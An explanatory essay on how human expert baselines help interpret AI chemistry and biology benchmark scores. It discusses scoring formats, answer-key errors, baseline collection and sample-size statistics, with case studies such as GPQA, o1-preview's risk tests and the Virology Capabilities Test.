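# Human expert baselines for reading AI benchmark scores in chemistry and biology

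## What a benchmark score leaves out, and what a human baseline adds

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to many AI models and score by one rule. Benchmarks in chemistry and biology have two main uses. Researchers use them to learn whether a model can help with laboratory science, and AI developers and government institutes use them to learn whether it could help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. The result is usually a percentage, which means little by itself, so testers often put the same questions to people and publish their score alongside it. The people's score is called a human baseline, or an expert baseline if they are trained in the field the benchmark covers.

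*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for how developers should report such tests, gives the example of a model that scores 60%. A reader cannot tell from that number alone what the model means for real-world risk. The score would mean something different in each of the standard's invented sample reports. In one, science undergraduates score 60%, so the model would only match novices. In another, fifteen specialists with PhDs average 62%, so the model would nearly match experts. A third has no human baseline, but a panel of biosecurity experts rated any score from 45% to 65% as moderately concerning.

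Part of the trouble is that a percentage depends on much besides what the model knows, starting with the form of the question.

### One question in three formats

In a school chemistry exercise, a student puts a spot of spinach extract on a silica-coated plate and stands the plate in solvent. As the solvent rises, it should carry the different pigments different distances. Instead, all the pigments travel to the top, just behind the solvent's leading edge, because the solvent is too polar for the silica to hold any of them back.

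In multiple choice, the test-taker picks the one correct answer from a short list. Which change is most likely to separate the pigments?

- A. Use a less polar solvent.
- B. Use a more polar solvent.
- C. Put more extract on the plate.
- D. Let the solvent run further up the plate.

The answer is A. In multiple response, the test-taker must select every correct statement in a list, and a partly correct selection earns nothing:

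1. The solvent was too polar for this plate.
2. A less polar solvent would leave the pigments lower on the plate.
3. Twice as much extract would separate the pigments.
4. The pigments stuck too strongly to the silica.
5. The pigments travelled almost as far as the solvent did.
6. Running the plate in the dark would separate the pigments.

Statements 1, 2 and 5 are correct. Someone who selects only 1 and 2 scores zero, the same as someone who selects 3 and 6.

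The open-ended version is just "Why did the pigments fail to separate, and what would you change?" The test-taker writes an answer, and a grader marks it against a key or a rubric. A rubric for this question might give one point for the cause, one for the remedy and one for suggesting a trial of several solvent mixtures.

All three versions test the same bit of chemistry, but a test-taker who vaguely remembers that polarity matters can narrow four options to two in the first, while in the last they have to think of polarity unprompted. McCaslin and colleagues add that the wording of multiple-choice options can steer a model toward the right one, and that scores on such tests may correlate poorly with scores on open-ended ones. However, some test designers have found multiple-response questions harder than open-ended ones, because good writing can mask a model's limited knowledge in free-text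 answers.

Open-ended questions are also harder to grade. A grader with a rigid key may reject a correct answer because it is in different units. Scores also depend on the cut-off for a correct answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduced FrontierScience, a science benchmark. A grading model marks each of its research questions out of ten, and an answer needs at least seven points to count as correct. An answer worth six points therefore adds nothing to the final percentage. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 25% on these questions, and might well have scored higher with a cut-off of five.

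### What moves a score besides ability

The chance level, which is the score that random guessing would get, varies widely between question formats. GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology that Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. The sample in *GPQA* from Inspect, a UK government software package for testing models, shows that each question has four options, so chance is 25%. On a multiple-response question with six statements, tossing a coin for each statement gets all six right one time in 64, or 1.6%. For open-ended questions, chance is close to zero. A model that knew 47% of the answers on a four-option test and guessed the rest would score about 60%.

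A model that knows some chemistry can also score below random guessing if it ignores the formatting instructions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, gives no points on GPQA when a model fails to state its answer in the required form.

Errors in the answer key lower the score that even a test-taker with perfect knowledge can expect, because correct answers that differ from the key are marked wrong. Rein and colleagues estimated that 74% of GPQA questions had uncontroversially correct answers. Someone who got all of those right and guessed on the other 26% would score about 80%.

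The virology part of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a popular multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects) is much worse. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, re-checked 100 randomly chosen virology questions by hand and found faults in 57 of them. The answer key was wrong for about a third of the sample, often on quite simple questions, perhaps because of mistakes in extracting the questions from a textbook. Other questions were unclear or had more than one right answer. They estimate an error rate of 6.49% for MMLU as a whole, so a reader who saw only that figure would not know how bad virology is. In college chemistry, more than 20% of the sampled questions were faulty.

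The effect on scores is large. Gema and colleagues compared the models' published scores with their scores on the sound questions alone. In virology, GPT-4o rose from 60% to 91% and Llama 3.1 405B from 57% to 93%. In college chemistry, GPT-4o rose from 61% to 71%. So on at least one real benchmark, a model that scored 60% could answer nearly every question that had a proper answer.

The re-checkers agreed less in virology than in chemistry (0.67 against 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so the count of 57 is partly a matter of judgement. Llama's jump from sixteenth place to first is also less dramatic than it looks. With only 43 sound questions left, each is worth more than two percentage points, so a single question separates 91% from 93%.

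All-or-nothing scoring compounds errors. If someone judges 80% of individual statements correctly and their errors are independent, they have a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of getting all six statements in a question right. For someone who judges 87% correctly, the chance is 43%. A seven-point difference in accuracy on individual statements therefore becomes a seventeen-point difference in expected score.

Real errors are probably not independent. If a person knows some topics thoroughly and others not at all, their errors will cluster in a few questions, and someone who is right on 80% of statements could get as many as 80% of the questions fully right. If the same errors were spread evenly, with one or two in every question, that person would score zero. The 26% figure therefore shows roughly how severe the rule is, but it can't be used to work out exactly how much a test-taker knows.

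### Placing a score between chance and expert level

With a chance level and an expert baseline in hand, there is a simple way to make 60% easier to read. It is to ask how much of the distance from guessing to expert performance the model's score covers:

rescaled score = (model − chance) / (expert − chance)

A result of 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and 1 means it matched the experts. On a four-option test where experts score 65%, a model with 60% gets (60 − 25) / (65 − 25), or 0.88, which is slightly below the experts. On a test where chance is near zero and experts score 22%, the same 60% becomes 60 / 22, or 2.7, which is far above them.

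Experts can score that low. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that experts scored 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory knowledge in virology. The other 172 questions require images.

A perfect score rescales to 1.9 on the first test and 4.5 on the second, so no model could reach 2.7 on the first, however good it was. This is one reason the rescaled number isn't a measure of ability and 2.7 doesn't mean "almost three times as good as an expert".

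The scoring rule also affects the rescaled score. Suppose each question on the second test has six statements to judge, credit requires judging all six correctly, and errors are independent. Experts who score 22% must then judge about 78% of the statements correctly, and a model that scores 60% must judge about 92% correctly. If the testers instead gave credit for each statement, chance would be 50% and the same answers would give a rescaled score of 1.5.

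The formula is also only as reliable as the expert score it uses. If the experts in the first example had scored 70% instead of 65%, the model's 0.88 would drop to 0.78. If experts barely beat chance, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value. The rescaled score is useful for seeing quickly whether a model scored above or below the experts and roughly how far it is from guessing, but it can't be used to rank models that took different tests.

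### How testers collect a baseline

How we read a benchmark score therefore depends heavily on the expert score, which someone has to measure. McCaslin and colleagues, who think expert performance is usually the most helpful comparison, list what a developer should disclose about measuring the expert score. Their invented sample report shows roughly what a careful baseline involves.

In the sample report, the testers first recruit fifteen people with PhDs in relevant fields through an existing network of experts, through referrals, and by writing to researchers who have recently published papers. "Expert" can mean many things, so the report should give each person's field and experience, along with anything that might skew the sample, such as drawing everyone from a single research group.

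The testers then have to settle the conditions. In the sample report, they set an eight-hour limit based on a trial with three other experts. Participants may use the internet and ordinary modelling software but not AI assistants, and they spend seven and a half minutes on a typical question. They earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of $50 to $200 for scores above certain levels. If all fifteen used the full eight hours, base pay would come to $24,000, which partly explains why many developers would rather reuse somebody else's baseline.

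Finally, the testers score the experts' answers, ideally by the same rule they apply to the model. For written answers, it helps if graders don't know whether a person or a model wrote them. Testers often give people a shorter test to save money, or let experts answer only the questions in their specialism. Either choice can shift the score, so the report should mention it.

These choices can raise or lower the baseline. People who are rushed, badly paid or without their usual reference works will score below their real ability, making the model look more capable, and more dangerous, than it is. Letting each expert skip unfamiliar topics has the opposite effect. The cleanest comparison is with a matched baseline, where people answer the same questions as the model, in the same format, with the same scoring and comparable tools.

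GPQA is a good first example, partly because its expert figures are reported inconsistently. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a catalogue from a company that tests models, gives the usual figures of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with access to the web. Chance is 25%, so the non-experts score only 0.23 on a scale where chance is 0 and the expert score is 1. Searching the web evidently did not help them much, which is what the question-writers intended when they called the test "Google-proof".

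Artificial Analysis attributes both figures, 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions. This looks like a mistake, because the figures almost certainly describe a wider set of GPQA questions. According to Vals AI, another company that tests models, a question got into Diamond only if the expert validators answered it correctly and no more than one in three non-experts did. The non-experts who checked these questions therefore could not have averaged more than 33.3%, and the experts should have scored far above 65%.

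The other expert score that people cite is about 70%, and it does come from Diamond. In September 2024 OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and announced that its o1 model had beaten them (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). The score itself, just under 70%, appears in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, an excerpt from a *Nature* news report. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how many experts took part, how long they had, what they could look up or how much they were paid.

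For Diamond, OpenAI's figure is still the better of the two. The original validators' correct answers decided which questions were included, so their own score on that subset would overstate their ability, whereas OpenAI's recruits had no part in the selection. In December 2025, however, OpenAI set "the expert baseline of 70%" beside GPT-4's 39% from the time of GPQA's release, without naming a subset. The 70% most likely dates from OpenAI's recruitment in 2024, but a reader could easily assume that both numbers came from the same test in 2023.

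The choice between 65% and 70% as the expert baseline hardly matters for current models. GPT-5.2 had reached 92% by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA as clearly saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for it to separate them. In chemistry and biology, the choice matters more for the claim that o1 was the first model to outscore human experts. OpenAI reports that o1 scored 77.3% on Diamond overall with one attempt per question, but that average combines 92.8% in physics with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. The biology score is about level with the experts' average across all three subjects, and the chemistry score is below it. OpenAI's announcement gives no separate score for the chemists among the experts, so it doesn't show whether o1 outscored them.

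## The case for expert performance as the reference point

Whether o1 outscored the chemists matters only if chemists are the right people to compare a model with. STREAM (McCaslin et al.) gives several reasons for preferring experts.

### Why experts, and not the previous model

One reason to use experts as the reference point is that people widely treat expert-level work as the mark of high competence. A reader who doesn't know what 44% on a virology test means will still understand "better than most virologists". Some developers also use comparisons with people in their risk categories. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic both count a model as high-risk if it can automate the work of a junior AI researcher.

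An expert score also changes less than the score of the latest model. Comparing a new model with the best earlier one is cheaper than using a human baseline, and McCaslin and colleagues accept this for developers who are well behind the leaders and can't afford to hire experts. But they warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each new model looks unremarkable next to its predecessors while absolute performance rises to a worrying level.

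The Virology Capabilities Test shows how this could happen. SecureBio, the pandemic-prevention organisation that built the test, reports in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6% and OpenAI's o3 43.8%. Anyone who compared each model only with the one before would have seen rises of four and then six points, but all three scored far above the virologists' average of 22.1%.

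Thresholds can drift upward in the same way. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author warned in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) that companies had begun setting their thresholds for concern so high that a real virologist might fall below them. Such a threshold is hard to defend, because a trained virologist has the skills to do serious harm.

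But the expert score is stable partly because testers measure one group of experts once and reuse the number for years. It would stay the same even if a second group would have scored quite differently.

The argument most relevant to weapons starts from the fear, described by McCaslin and colleagues, that models will act as "capability multipliers", letting novices do dangerous things that used to require highly trained people. If that is the fear, the important question is whether a model can stand in for the expert a novice doesn't have. Comparing the model's score with an expert baseline gives at least a rough answer.

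### From a score to a risk threshold

Developers' own risk thresholds are based on the same fear. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) compared the thresholds in place in June 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a threshold for a model that could meaningfully help people with few resources and a moderate science background. Anthropic and OpenAI also had a higher threshold for a model that could meaningfully help well-resourced experts.

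These thresholds concern what people could do with a model's help, which a question-and-answer benchmark doesn't measure. To connect a score to a threshold, one has to argue that novices fail mainly because they lack expertise, that a human expert's advice would supply it, that the model's advice is as good as the expert's, and that a novice could follow that advice in the lab. A benchmark with an expert baseline tests only the third claim, so the others need separate evidence.

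McCaslin and colleagues want developers to write this argument down. In their sample text, the would-be attackers are a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. The stated assumption is that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such groups, so PhD-level advice on technique would be concerning. If the main barrier were something else, such as getting equipment, an expert-level score on a test of technique would matter much less.

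A score that matches the experts' is enough to cause concern about novices, but it is only a starting point under the higher thresholds, which deal with experts. People with PhDs gain little from an adviser who knows less than they do, so a model would probably have to outperform them at something, or work much faster, before it helped them much.

### Ruling a danger out

Developers can't test the feared event, so they often try to rule it out by testing the model on an easier task. Clear failure on that task is evidence that the model lacks the capability. For example, a model that can't pick from four options the reason spinach pigments failed to separate on a chromatography plate is unlikely to be able to coach a beginner through a week of failed plates.

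A pass is much weaker evidence than a fail. Suppose 95% of models that can coach a beginner would pass a certain test, and half of the models that cannot would pass it too. Someone who initially gives a model a 50% chance of having this ability should lower that to 9% if the model fails, but raise it only to 66% if the model passes.

The argument works only if the test is easier than the real task and the model fails it. Nobody can judge whether the model failed without a human score. A model's score of 70% is a clear failure if people who can do the real task get 95%, but if those people get 68%, the model's score doesn't rule out that it can do the task too.

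It also matters whose scores set the threshold. One of STREAM's invented examples sets it at 60%, the score of science undergraduates. A model that scores below this almost certainly lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, while a score above it is only minor evidence of that ability and calls for more tests. The undergraduate threshold is more cautious than an expert one, because a model that scores below the experts but above the undergraduates might still know things that a beginner doesn't.

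McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to say whether they set the threshold before or after running the test. The hypothetical developer in their example registers the threshold with an outside party in advance, which makes it harder to change after seeing the score.

Developers have disagreed about what to do when tests can't rule out a risk. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, saying it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. Ho and Berg largely supported the decision, although they didn't think the tests gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had made the opposite choice, although its evidence was arguably no more reassuring.

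### The o1-preview tests

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and rated its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk "medium". It had rated GPT-4o "low". A medium rating meant the model could meaningfully help existing experts create a known threat. A high rating would have meant it could enable someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create one. The difference mattered commercially because OpenAI (2024) allowed itself to deploy only models that it rated "medium" or below with safeguards in place.

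OpenAI stopped at medium, reasoning that creating such a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model can't replace. It was developing a laboratory test of this with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released the model before the test was complete. In the system card, its published report of the model's test results and safety findings, OpenAI relied on three multiple-choice tests as early indicators.

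Luca Righetti, who later co-wrote STREAM, went through the three tests. For each, he asked whether it was clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and whether o1-preview had clearly failed it. (His employer at the time, Open Philanthropy, had funded two of the three.)

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can identify the fix for a laboratory protocol that the question-writers have deliberately spoiled. Righetti thought it easier than real bench work, so a clear failure would have been solid evidence that a model could not do that work. OpenAI's graph showed GPT-4o at 57% and a near-final version of o1-preview at 74.5%, and a note put the final model at 81%. OpenAI gave no human score, but Righetti found that the benchmark's creators had measured experts with web search at about 79%. The final model had therefore done about as well as the experts.

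OpenAI's *o1 system card* warned that figures for the production model might "vary slightly". On ProtocolQA, the difference between the two versions was enough to move the model from just below the experts to just above them. o1-preview's two-point lead is too small to show that it was better than the experts, but Righetti's argument didn't depend on that. Even 74.5% is not a clear failure when experts get 79%. It was also unclear whether the model could search the web, as the experts could. If it couldn't, the experts had easier conditions, and the result is even harder to read as a failure.

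Another test covered tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people rarely write down. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific helped create it, and OpenAI described the answers as obscure to anyone outside the field. GPT-4o scored 66.7% and the near-final o1-preview scored 69.1%. OpenAI published neither an expert score nor an example question, so Righetti could only reason by analogy with other hard multiple-choice tests, such as GPQA and the virology part of MMLU. If this test's answer key had as many faults as theirs, 69% might already be as high as an expert could score.

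OpenAI's system card for the full o1 model, published in December 2024, includes two expert scores for what appears to be the same test. The median expert scored 57%, and the consensus baseline, which is the score of a group's pooled answers, was 80%. Every model OpenAI tested beat the median expert, but none beat the pooled answers.

If this was the same test, o1-preview had scored twelve points above the median expert in September, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated "low", had scored almost ten points above. Both fell well short of the consensus baseline.

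The model clearly trailed the experts only on Cloning Scenarios, a set of puzzles about joining pieces of DNA. It scored 39.4% to the experts' 60%, but the experts had specialised software for these puzzles that the model lacked.

Righetti concluded that these tests couldn't show whether o1-preview could help a novice make a weapon, and he doubted that OpenAI knew. He credited the company with publishing enough for outsiders to check its reasoning, which most of its competitors had not done.

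Expert scores also help explain why a model's scores differ between benchmarks. The model o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA but 36% on BioLP-bench, another test of troubleshooting biology protocols. AI Frontiers gives average expert scores of 79% for ProtocolQA and 38% for BioLP-bench, so the model roughly matched the experts on both tests, and BioLP-bench is harder.

Expert scores don't always explain why models' results differ between benchmarks. An older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA and GPT-4o scored 53%, but on BioLP-bench they scored 7.1% and 17%. Dividing both BioLP-bench scores by the same expert score can't explain why GPT-4o did more than twice as well. The experts also had different levels of training, since BioLP-bench used graduate students and ProtocolQA used people with PhDs.

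STREAM draws heavily on Righetti's checklist for reading reports of this kind, and one of its rules applies directly to the ProtocolQA case. A developer gets credit for a human baseline only if its own report includes the figure, so that readers don't have to look for it in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Jasper Götting and colleagues at SecureBio, working with the Center for AI Safety, published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Its expert baseline is probably the best example of the kind McCaslin and colleagues have in mind, because the project devoted so much of its work to the experts.

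The original test has 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with only text. (The *Beam* report's counts of 172 and 107 presumably describe a later version.) Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The multiple-response question about the spinach plate, with a photograph added, would be a harmless example. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

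SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. All had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions, drawn from problems in their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. SecureBio also removed any question that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322. AI Frontiers reports 57 virologists instead of 68, possibly because some contributors had no questions in the final set.

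For the baseline, SecureBio asked virologists to name their areas of expertise and gave each of them questions from those areas, excluding any they had helped to write or review. Each question was multiple-response, with four to ten statements to judge. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which several of the test's creators co-wrote, describes these conditions.

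SecureBio's account doesn't include the number of virologists who took the baseline test. SecureBio and AI Frontiers report models that beat 53%, 67%, 75%, 81%, 89% and 94% of the experts, which hints at a group of at least 36, the smallest size that could produce all six percentages.

The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the leading model, o3, scored 43.8% on the whole test. Because those scores cover somewhat different questions, SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered. The model outscored 94% of the virologists, which in a group of 36 would leave two who did at least as well.

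This comparison favours the experts in some ways, since the questions came from their chosen fields and they could search the web. Even so, weaker models also beat most of the virologists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 75% of them and GPT-4o beat 53%. According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had released in February 2024, more than a year before anyone published the comparison.

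### How 22% can be a good anchor

The expert average of 22% is low in large part because the scoring is all-or-nothing, so people who judge most statements correctly can still get few questions fully right. The low average is therefore weaker evidence against the experts or the test than it seems.

A reference score has to mark a known level of skill and be well above what guessing or untrained people would score, but it doesn't have to be high. Random guessing would score about 6% even if every question had only four statements, so the virologists scored far above chance.

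The experts also scored far above novices. Zhang and colleagues gave 60 of the questions to people without biology training. Those in the control group, who could search the web but not use AI models, scored 5.1%, against 22.2% for the experts, even though the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had at most 30. On a scale where chance is 0 and the expert score is 1, the novices score about 0.2, close to the 0.23 for GPQA's non-experts. The low expert score on the virology test has done little or nothing to reduce its ability to separate trained people from untrained ones.

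The gap is partly due to how SecureBio chose the questions. It had removed those that non-experts could answer by searching, which was bound to lower the scores of later novices with the same tools. The novice group also had only ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. Science graduates might have scored closer to the virologists.

A low expert score leaves more room to measure how far models exceed experts. Experts get 79% on ProtocolQA, so only 21 points remain to distinguish a model that is slightly better than they are from one that is vastly better, and faulty questions may use up some of those points. On the virology test, 78 points remain. In June 2025, Ho and Berg wrote that models had largely saturated two of the three public biology benchmarks that developers used most, and that the virology test was the exception. They noted that Anthropic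 had described it as saturated because models had passed the expert baseline. They thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was still only 43.8%.

Experts could also score low because the answer key contains errors. SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. Ho and Berg considered it implausible that half the questions were faulty, given how carefully experts had reviewed them. That seems right, but a smaller error rate is still possible and would lower the scores of both experts and models.

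SecureBio's explanation is that each answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, and that individual virologists were worse than expected at finding it. Virologists specialise narrowly, even within their own fields. When an experiment fails, they normally show the results to several colleagues, which the rules of the baseline didn't allow. The 22% is therefore the score of one virologist working alone for half an hour at most. Even that much help would be useful to a novice with no contacts in the field, so the score is a sensible reference point for the fear that a model will serve as the adviser such a novice lacks, but it is a much weaker guide to what a working laboratory could do.

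### What the position does not claim

STREAM is a reporting standard, and McCaslin and colleagues say that it doesn't assess the tests themselves. A developer could satisfy all 28 of its criteria with badly flawed tests and a badly flawed risk assessment, as long as the report gave outsiders enough information to spot the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues also warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

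They allow a developer to leave out the human baseline if collecting one would be illegal, dangerous or too expensive, or if it would be uninformative because weaker models already far outperform the experts. The developer must then explain the omission and provide another comparison, such as thresholds from a panel of specialists.

They don't treat beating the experts as proof that a model is dangerous either. In one of their invented reports, a developer moves a model into a higher risk tier if it meets at least three of five conditions. One is scoring above the average expert on two or more chemistry and biology benchmarks. Another concerns uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with ordinary resources such as web search.

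Ho and Berg make the same distinction more sharply, finding a poor benchmark score reassuring but a good one "highly ambiguous". They consider the Virology Capabilities Test more informative about real-world risk than the other common public benchmarks, and they think that beating its experts is some evidence that models could help amateurs. But they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions or similar formats. SecureBio says the test doesn't measure how hazardous a model is, since virologists use all of its techniques every day for beneficial research.

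## The case that most human baselines are too weak to compare with

SecureBio took unusual care with its virologist baseline. Some researchers argue that less careful baselines can't support claims that a model is better or worse than people. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) make this argument about AI testing in general in *Position*, a paper at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They consider human baselines vital for interpreting a model's score, but object that people often call models "super-human" when the methods behind the human scores are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the difference.

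They first reviewed research on AI evaluation and on measurement theory, the study of how to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as ability. Based on this research, they recommended how to design, run and report a baseline, and condensed the recommendations into a checklist. They then checked 115 human baselines against it and found shortcomings in the methods.

The 115 baselines come from tests of general-purpose models, so the review doesn't show whether baselines in chemistry and biology are better or worse than those in other fields. A checklist also can't fully distinguish careless work from careful work that was poorly described. This distinction makes little difference to a reader interpreting a score, because outsiders can't check an undescribed baseline either way.

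Poor description is common in a related practice, in which researchers ask people to judge long texts written by models. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that 15% of the papers in its sample omit the number of texts judged, 23% omit the number of judges, and only 29% mention payment. None used a power analysis, which calculates in advance how large a sample must be to detect a difference. These people were grading texts, not taking a test, so the percentages don't carry over to expert baselines, but the researchers who collect each kind of data work in much the same field and probably have similar habits.

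*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard, which all three auditors helped write. For most tests, two of them graded the report separately, and all three then settled the disagreements. They also sent their grades to the companies for comment. The companies had written the reports before STREAM existed. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the audit probably shows the better end of the industry's reporting.

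Even so, Google gave no human scores for its chemistry and biology benchmarks and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues looked up the published expert scores and added them. Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests, and close enough on the other three that the gap could be noise. A reader of Google's own report would have learned only that the new model did somewhat better than its predecessors, which is the "ratcheting" problem in practice. (On the virology test, the experts had faced a harder format than Gemini, so that comparison flatters the model.)

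This was a failure to copy out existing numbers, which is easy to fix. It is harder to determine whether those numbers were any good.

### Who counts as an expert

A human baseline can be drawn from almost any group of people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose one for judging how close AI has come to general human ability. They would recruit a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and give them the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model. They would then report the percentage of these people the model outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning. They want a representative sample to capture the whole range of human ability, and educated adults because much of the knowledge needed in real situations comes with age and schooling.

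A representative sample of adults is a sensible baseline for memory or attention, but nearly useless for a virology test. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 5.1% on virology questions, even with web search. A representative sample would presumably do about as badly, and a model with modest knowledge of virology would be rated "above human level".

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that human baselines can give the impression that there is a standard human ability. "Human level" means little unless testers name the group they measured, because a sample of the entire world population would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, and models would match it more easily than they would match a sample of healthy, educated adults.

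The term "expert" has the same problem on a smaller scale. SecureBio required at least a year of graduate-level research in virology. OpenAI has used people with PhDs, and in one case also required more than a year in the laboratory. These are reasonable rules for a test of general laboratory competence, but some tests require much narrower experience.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a tacit-knowledge test, built with Gryphon Scientific, whose troubleshooting questions can be answered only by people who have tried the protocol themselves. A harmless equivalent would be a question about why the green bands on a chromatography plate of spinach extract faded overnight. Somebody who has run many such plates will suspect that the plate was left in the light. An excellent chemist with a PhD in another speciality may never have seen this happen, and is close to a novice on that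 question.

A low expert score on a tacit-knowledge test may mean that the questions are hard, or that the testers asked the wrong experts. SecureBio addresses this by giving each expert only the questions in their own field. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the AI company Reflection, shows that SecureBio has done the same for two of its other tests, one on molecular biology and one on human pathogens. This measures specialists' knowledge more fairly, but it can affect the comparison with the model if their questions are harder or easier than the full set.

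### Time and pay

Even well-chosen experts can score below their ability if they don't have enough time. Suppose a group of chemists would get 70% on a four-option test with enough time, but the time limit forces them to guess on a fifth of the questions. Their score falls to 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 25, or 61%. A model that scores 65% then appears to beat them, although they would have beaten it in a longer session.

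A flat fee per question can similarly weaken a baseline, because it pays people for finishing. An expert who is fairly sure of an answer has no financial reason to spend another twenty minutes checking it, whereas a scientist whose own experiment has failed may spend a week finding out why. A bonus for high scores, like the one in STREAM's sample report, gives people a reason to check. Models don't get bored or tired, so weak incentives lower only the human scores.

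Some baselines may instead be too high, because people who work from home for a performance bonus might secretly ask an AI model for help. The size of either effect on real chemistry and biology tests is an open question, but a reader who knows the time limit, the pay and the supervision can at least guess which way the score is likely to be wrong.

### What twelve experts can tell you

The error from testing only a few people is easier to calculate. One example is TroubleshootingBench, a benchmark that OpenAI describes in the GPT-5.5 card. Scientists with PhDs wrote down protocols they had used in their own laboratories. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly so that a model couldn't simply recall the original. For each protocol they wrote three questions, each describing a mistake in carrying it out and the failed result. The set has 52 protocols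 and 156 questions.

OpenAI gave the test to twelve other experts with PhDs. Suppose their scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, which means roughly that a typical expert landed 15 points away from the group's average. (This is an assumption, as OpenAI doesn't give the spread.) The uncertainty in the average is then:

standard error = 15 / √12 ≈ 4.3 points

95% interval = ±2.2 × 4.3 ≈ ±9.5 points

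The multiplier of 2.2 is the usual one for a group of twelve. It would be 1.96 for a very large group.

If the twelve experts averaged 50%, the average for all such experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. A model that scored 57% would look better than the experts, but a second group of twelve recruited the same way could easily average 58%.

Recruiting more people helps slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of their number. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 100 experts, whose base pay would total up to $160,000 at the rates in STREAM's sample report. The interval also covers only chance in who took part. If all twelve trained in the same laboratory, or were all in a hurry, the average could be much further off than the interval suggests.

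According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST, the US standards agency, call for confidence intervals. But most concrete recommendations assume large benchmarks, and there is virtually no guidance on which methods to use with fewer than 100 samples.

OpenAI's "indicative threshold" for models is the 80th percentile of its twelve experts' scores, a more demanding reference than their average. About four-fifths of the group scored below this threshold of 36.4%. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average expert would have scored only about 24%, and a model that scored 30% would beat the average expert but still fall below the threshold.

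This threshold is also less certain. A common method places the 80th percentile of twelve scores four-fifths of the way from the fourth-highest to the third-highest, so it depends on only two people's scores. If the third-highest scorer had done five points worse and still come third, the threshold would have dropped by four points. There is also a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that a random group of twelve includes nobody from the top fifth of the profession, in which case even the group's best score is below the true 80th percentile.

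Without assuming a bell curve, we can say only that the true 80th percentile lies between the sixth-highest and the highest of the twelve scores about 91% of the time. Twelve people are too few for the usual 95% interval. Burnell and colleagues considered asking whether a model matches the best person in the sample, but they noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, and used the 99th percentile in their example.

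### Median, percentile or pooled answers

Testers also have to choose which expert score to report, and the choice can change whether a model appears to beat experts. On the Gryphon test, the o1 card reports a median expert score of 57% and a consensus baseline of 80%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports a score of 63% for the 80th percentile of experts with PhDs.

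If GPT-4o's 66.7% comes from the same test, someone could accurately say that it outscored about four-fifths of the experts, or that it scored 13 points below the expert baseline.

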